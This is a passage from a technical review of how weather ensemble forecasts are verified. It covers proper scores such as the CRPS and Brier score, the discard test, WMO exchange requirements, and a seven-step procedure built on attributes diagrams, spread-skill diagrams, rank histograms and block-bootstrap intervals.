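The CRPS, however, was better for dropout (0.020) than for quantile regression (0.034). Haynes and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on single scores. If they applied the CRPS to the distribution of the members' probabilities, it can also reward a useless forecast. A network that always forecast 0% would score 0 at every pixel without a storm and 1 at every pixel with one, for an average of 0.0075, which is better than either network's score. The Brier score of the mean probability doesn't have this problem, because it is proper.

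The discard test is also easier to pass when the event is rare. For the dropout network, removing the 10% of pixels with the largest spread cut the frequency of storms from 0.8% of all pixels to 0.2% of those remaining, so the discarded pixels included more than three-quarters of the storm pixels. The error fell at 18 of 19 steps, but mostly because the remaining pixels contained hardly any storms. Any spread that rises with the probability of a storm would give a similar result, even if it added no information beyond that probability.

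## What the verification literature recommends

Developers of neural-network ensembles often judge the spread by one average ratio. Verification specialists have for decades advised against relying on a single number, and they recommend more than weather centres routinely exchange.

### Several qualities, no single number

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good. It can match the forecaster's real judgement (consistency), match what happens (quality) or help someone decide (value). Murphy divided quality into nine attributes, which *Forecast verification* lists as bias, association, accuracy, skill, reliability, resolution, sharpness, discrimination and uncertainty. Discrimination is the difference between forecasts made before events and those made before non-events.

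One number can't cover all this. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) gives the example of a forecaster who can choose from 13 probabilities for a yes-or-no event. That makes 26 combinations of forecast and outcome, and since their frequencies add up to one, a full description takes 25 numbers. A 50-member ensemble can produce 51 different probabilities, so a full description takes 101 numbers for a single event.

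Brown's own example is a set of forecasts of aircraft icing near large US cities.

| | Issued 12–18 hours ahead | Issued 1–8 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast probability | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Frequency of icing | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Average forecast when icing occurred | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average forecast when it did not | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Standard deviation of the forecasts | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The earlier forecasts have no overall bias. The later ones are 0.11 too high on average, but they are sharper and separate icing from no icing twice as well. These figures imply Brier scores of about 0.21 and 0.17, so the later forecasts are better overall. But you can't tell from the score that subtracting 0.11 from them would improve them further.

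Correcting one attribute can also damage another. *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a training page from the US Developmental Testbed Center (DTC), describes a developer who fixes a model's bias and reliability but makes its accuracy and resolution worse. Murphy adds that forecasts measured on only one dimension of quality can improve on that measure while becoming less valuable to users.

According to Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, proper scores are for ranking competing forecasts, while histograms and similar displays are for finding out what is wrong with one of them. Murphy and Winkler had already taken this diagnostic approach in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992), which uses a set of graphs and measures to examine US rain forecasts.

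### Sharpness subject to calibration

The most influential rule for combining calibration and sharpness comes from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, who recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They also recommend assessing sharpness, particularly when ranking forecasters. They tested three methods on 5,136 two-hour forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border.

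| Method | PIT histogram | Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest wind speed plus recent errors | Flat | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Standard time-series model | Dome | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Model using nearby weather towers | Flat | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The simplest method had a flat histogram but the worst score. A verifier who looked only at histograms would have preferred it to the time-series model.

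How strict the calibration must be is less clear. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that the sharpest forecaster who is calibrated strictly enough is the ideal one, but they show that a flat PIT histogram is not a strict enough test. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 on half the days and 0.25 on the other half. In their construction, a forecaster could issue standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.40 and still have an exactly flat histogram. The average forecast variance would be 0.39, compared with a true average of 0.53, so this forecaster would be sharper than the ideal one. The spread-skill diagram would reveal the fault, because the errors would have standard deviations of 1 and 0.25, not 0.79 and 0.40.

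### What weather centres have to report

The current manual of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2023) requires centres that run global ensembles to supply scores for the ensemble mean, the average spread and the CRPS, every 24 hours of lead time, for the northern extratropics, the southern extratropics and the tropics. Centres should also supply reliability tables if they can. These show how often each event happened for each forecast probability, and a lead centre uses them to produce Brier skill scores and reliability diagrams with frequency distributions.

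| Diagnostic | Status in the monthly WMO exchange |
|---|---|
| Error of the mean and average spread, by lead time | Mandatory |
| CRPS | Mandatory |
| Reliability tables | Recommended |
| Error grouped by spread | Absent |
| Rank histograms | Absent |
| Long-run variance of the members | Absent |

For seasonal forecasts, the same manual makes reliability diagrams mandatory.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) runs the lead centre for verification of ensemble prediction systems. In its *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024), JMA lists 13 centres and asks centres to verify the raw ensemble, without statistical correction. Some centres' results are still unavailable, according to the exchange's public website, *Lead Centre on Verification of Ensemble Prediction System*.

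The guideline's sample files come from Japan's 25-member ensemble in October 2003. For temperature at 850 hPa nine days ahead, the spread is 3.563 and the error 3.676, a ratio of 0.97. This looks slightly underdispersive because the guideline's formula for spread divides by the number of members and leaves out the correction for ensemble size. A reader can make the correction by multiplying the spread by √(26/24), which raises the ratio to 1.01.

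The sample reliability table covers one-day forecasts of unusually high pressure, more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal. The forecast probability averages 7.1%, but the event occurred only 5.5% of the time. Every forecast probability above zero was too high. For example, forecasts of 40% came true 19% of the time, and forecasts of 80% came true 65% of the time. The same ensemble had about 28% more spread than error for one-day pressure forecasts, after correcting for ensemble size. Too much spread can't explain the whole pattern, because it would make the 80% forecasts come true more often than stated. Either the ensemble forecast pressure too high on average, or it exaggerated departures from normal. The table for unusually low pressure could show which fault is present, because a high bias would make low pressure happen more often than forecast, while exaggeration would make it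 happen less often.

National services vary in what else they calculate. COMET's *Standard Verification for ENSEMBLE PREDICTION MODEL SYSTEMS*, from the Italian weather service, lists the parts of the Brier score, spread, error, confidence intervals and "outliers". Outliers are normally observations that fall outside the whole ensemble, which are counted in the two end bars of a rank histogram.

ECMWF's teaching material *Ensemble Verification II* includes rank histograms and recommends testing the spread both over a whole region and locally. Software also influences practice. A user who follows the spread-skill example for METviewer, the display program for the widely used MET verification tools, gets only a comparison of average spread and skill at each lead time, without grouping by spread or confidence intervals.

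### A procedure in seven steps

Each step below has a source, but no single source gives the whole sequence. The order is a synthesis, in which checks that affect how to read later ones come first.

### Step 1: choose the truth and state its error

WMO tells centres to verify most quantities against their own analysis, which is convenient but not independent of the centre's short forecasts. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, from ECMWF's 2009 seminar, compares four centres' ensembles, using a reanalysis nearly independent of all four as the truth.

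*Forecast verification* accepts ignoring observation errors if they are much smaller than the forecast errors. An observation error a quarter the size of the forecast error raises the measured error by 3%, which is usually harmless, but one half the size raises it by 12%, which is not.

It is a warning sign if switching to another credible estimate of the truth changes the conclusion about the spread at short lead times. The remedy is to report both results and correct the spread-skill ratio and the histograms for observation error.

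### Step 2: check the mean and the long-run variance

Leutbecher recommends checking the model's climate, including its mean and variance, with the same random perturbations that the ensemble uses. These perturbations can change the climate. An early ECMWF scheme for perturbing the model physics made rain of more than 30 mm in six hours about three times as common in the tropics as in the unperturbed model. The scheme still improved the ensemble's probabilistic skill, especially in the tropics, so skill scores alone would have been a reason to keep it. A revised version produced far fewer of these events and more spread.

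Verifiers should check the average error and the members' day-to-day variability separately for each place and season. If the average error isn't zero, they should subtract it. If the members vary too much or too little from day to day, they should rescale the members' departures from normal. Adding spread before making these corrections could hide either fault.

### Step 3: draw attributes diagrams at several thresholds

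WMO's list of events is a good starting point. For pressure and temperature, it uses thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above and below normal. If the quantity is normally distributed, it passes these thresholds 16%, 6.7% and 2.3% of the time in each direction. The rarest events would each happen about twice in a 90-day season at one place, so testing them requires a long record or many places, with consistency bars to show the scatter.

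WMO also uses fixed thresholds, such as 25 mm of rain in a day. A hemisphere-wide table for that event mixes deserts with rainy coasts, which can create the false skill that Hamill and Juras described. Verifiers should therefore split the table by climate.

In short forecasts, such as those two days ahead, the ensemble spread is so small compared with the climatological range that the probability of a windy day is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, so the attributes diagram barely tests the spread. Leutbecher solves this by defining the event relative to the ensemble mean, for example as an outcome more than one typical error above it.

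A curve that lies entirely on one side of the diagonal suggests a bias. If forecasts look reliable for common events but not for rare ones, the long-run variance is the likely cause, and the verifier should return to step 2. If users need forecasts of only one event, relabelling the probabilities is enough.

### Step 4: draw the spread-skill diagram

Leutbecher recommends removing the bias first, if possible, and then dividing the forecasts by spread into 20 groups with equal counts. Leutbecher corrects for ensemble size when there are 20 members or fewer and considers the correction negligible for 50. If the groups have equal width instead, readers also need a histogram of the spreads.

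In forecasts of 500-hPa height for the winter of 2008–09, Canada's ensemble had the most reliable spread one and two days ahead. One day ahead, the ensembles from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US centre had too much variance when their spread was large and too little when it was small. Yet ECMWF's ensemble had the best CRPS, because its mean was more accurate. Reliable spread is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer one system to another.

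If the curve is too flat, the verifier should first treat one member as the truth to find out how flat the curve would be for a perfect ensemble of the same size. Any extra flatness means the spread varies too much from case to case. Developers can shrink the spread towards its average or revise the starting perturbations. Leutbecher expected ECMWF's spread early in the forecast to improve once the centre took perturbations from an ensemble of analyses.

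### Step 5: draw histograms, overall and by situation

Gneiting and colleagues still consider the PIT histogram a key tool. The scores package offers both PIT and rank histograms. Its PIT function also provides numerical measures of bias and dispersion, but the rank histogram is safer for small ensembles.

Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that flat and U-shaped histograms can mislead, which is the reason to draw them by season, region and weather type as well as for all cases.

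*Forecast verification* suggests that verifiers can also group cases by the intensity of the observations, but Leutbecher rules this out because a group must not depend on observations made after those used to start the forecast. Leutbecher's rule is safer, because selecting days by their outcome can make even a perfect forecaster look biased.

If the histograms slope in opposite directions in winter and summer, each season needs its own bias correction. If every group's histogram is U-shaped and step 2 found nothing wrong, the ensemble probably needs more spread.

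### Step 6: report sharpness and a proper score

For sharpness, Gneiting and colleagues draw box plots of the widths of the prediction intervals, because an average width does not show how much the widths vary. The proper score is usually the CRPS, which is compared with the CRPS of climatology. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen advise choosing the benchmark with care, because a skill score can be improper even when it is calculated from a proper score.

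Leutbecher adds a harder benchmark, the ensemble mean with a fixed spread taken from past errors, to test whether day-to-day changes in spread improve the forecast. For ECMWF's wind forecasts in the winter of 2008–09, the ensemble at five days scored as well on the CRPS as the fixed-spread forecast did at a lead time about four hours shorter. The gain was 11 hours on the logarithmic score, which depends on the forecast density at the outcome and penalizes too little spread more severely. At two days, the gain was 1.5 hours on the CRPS and zero on the logarithmic score.

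If an ensemble doesn't beat climatology after recalibration, it lacks information, which more recalibration can't add. If it beats climatology but not the fixed-spread forecast, its mean is useful but its changing spread isn't, and users could take the error bars from past errors instead. *Evaluation and calibration of weather forecasts* (2006), a textbook chapter, favors improving the forecast system over correcting its output, which requires a long record of past forecasts.

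### Step 7: put intervals on everything

Jolliffe and Stephenson deal with statistical significance in the opening chapter of their textbook *Forecast Verification*, before they come to individual scores. For the intervals, WMO suggests a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive days so that neighbouring days stay together:

1. Cut the record into blocks of three days, keeping the whole map for each day.
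2. Draw blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until the new record is as long as the original.
3. Recalculate every ratio, curve point and histogram bar.
4. Repeat many times and report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

WMO takes the three-day block length from a 2007 study of a Canadian ensemble by Candille and colleagues. Leutbecher says the length should depend on how strongly successive forecasts are correlated. Suppose the daily differences between squared error and ensemble variance have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, and that it halves with each further day. Resampling single days would then make the interval for the average difference 42% too narrow. Three-day blocks would leave it 22% too narrow, and ten-day blocks 7%. But a 90-day season contains only nine ten-day blocks, so the width of an interval based on them would be unstable.

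An interval for the spread-skill ratio that includes 1 doesn't prove that the spread is right, particularly if the interval is wide. The remedy for a wide interval is a longer record, for example from reforecasts, rather than a change to the ensemble. Outsiders can't compute the interval from the WMO exchange tables, because they contain one monthly value for each lead time.

### Keep the spread summaries or replace them?

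WMO requires every global centre to report average ensemble spread and error each month. Leutbecher calls comparing the two versatile, and ECMWF has used the comparison to improve its ensemble. In 2002 that ensemble had too much spread early in the forecast and too little later in the forecast. A more active version of the model physics was eventually able to produce enough spread by itself, so developers reduced the initial perturbations by 30%, which removed the early excess.

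Dirkson and Buehner propose separate checks of bias, variance and predictability instead of a single comparison of spread and error, because matching the two can reward a developer for adding noise. Leutbecher presents the match as a necessary condition for an unbiased ensemble and doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

The two positions differ mainly on what the average ratio should be used for. It takes little computation and suits a centre that wants to notice when its system changes, but it is a poor target for tuning.

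Keeping the old summaries and adding the new checks would also cost little. Let S² be the average ensemble variance, E² the mean squared error of the ensemble mean, and Vx and Vy the long-run variances of a member and of the truth. The covariance between two members is then

Cxx = Vx − S²

and the covariance between a member and the truth is

Cxy = ½(bias² + Cxx + S²/M + Vy − E²)

For the simulated 50-member ensemble whose members were too variable, Vx is 4, S² is 0.70, Vy is 1 and E² is 0.714. The formulas give 3.30 and 1.80, which match the simulation. A centre that already calculates spread and error therefore needs only the bias and the two long-run variances to run Dirkson and Buehner's check. It would have to calculate these at each grid point and for each season before averaging, because the variance over a whole hemisphere mostly reflects the difference between warm and cold places.
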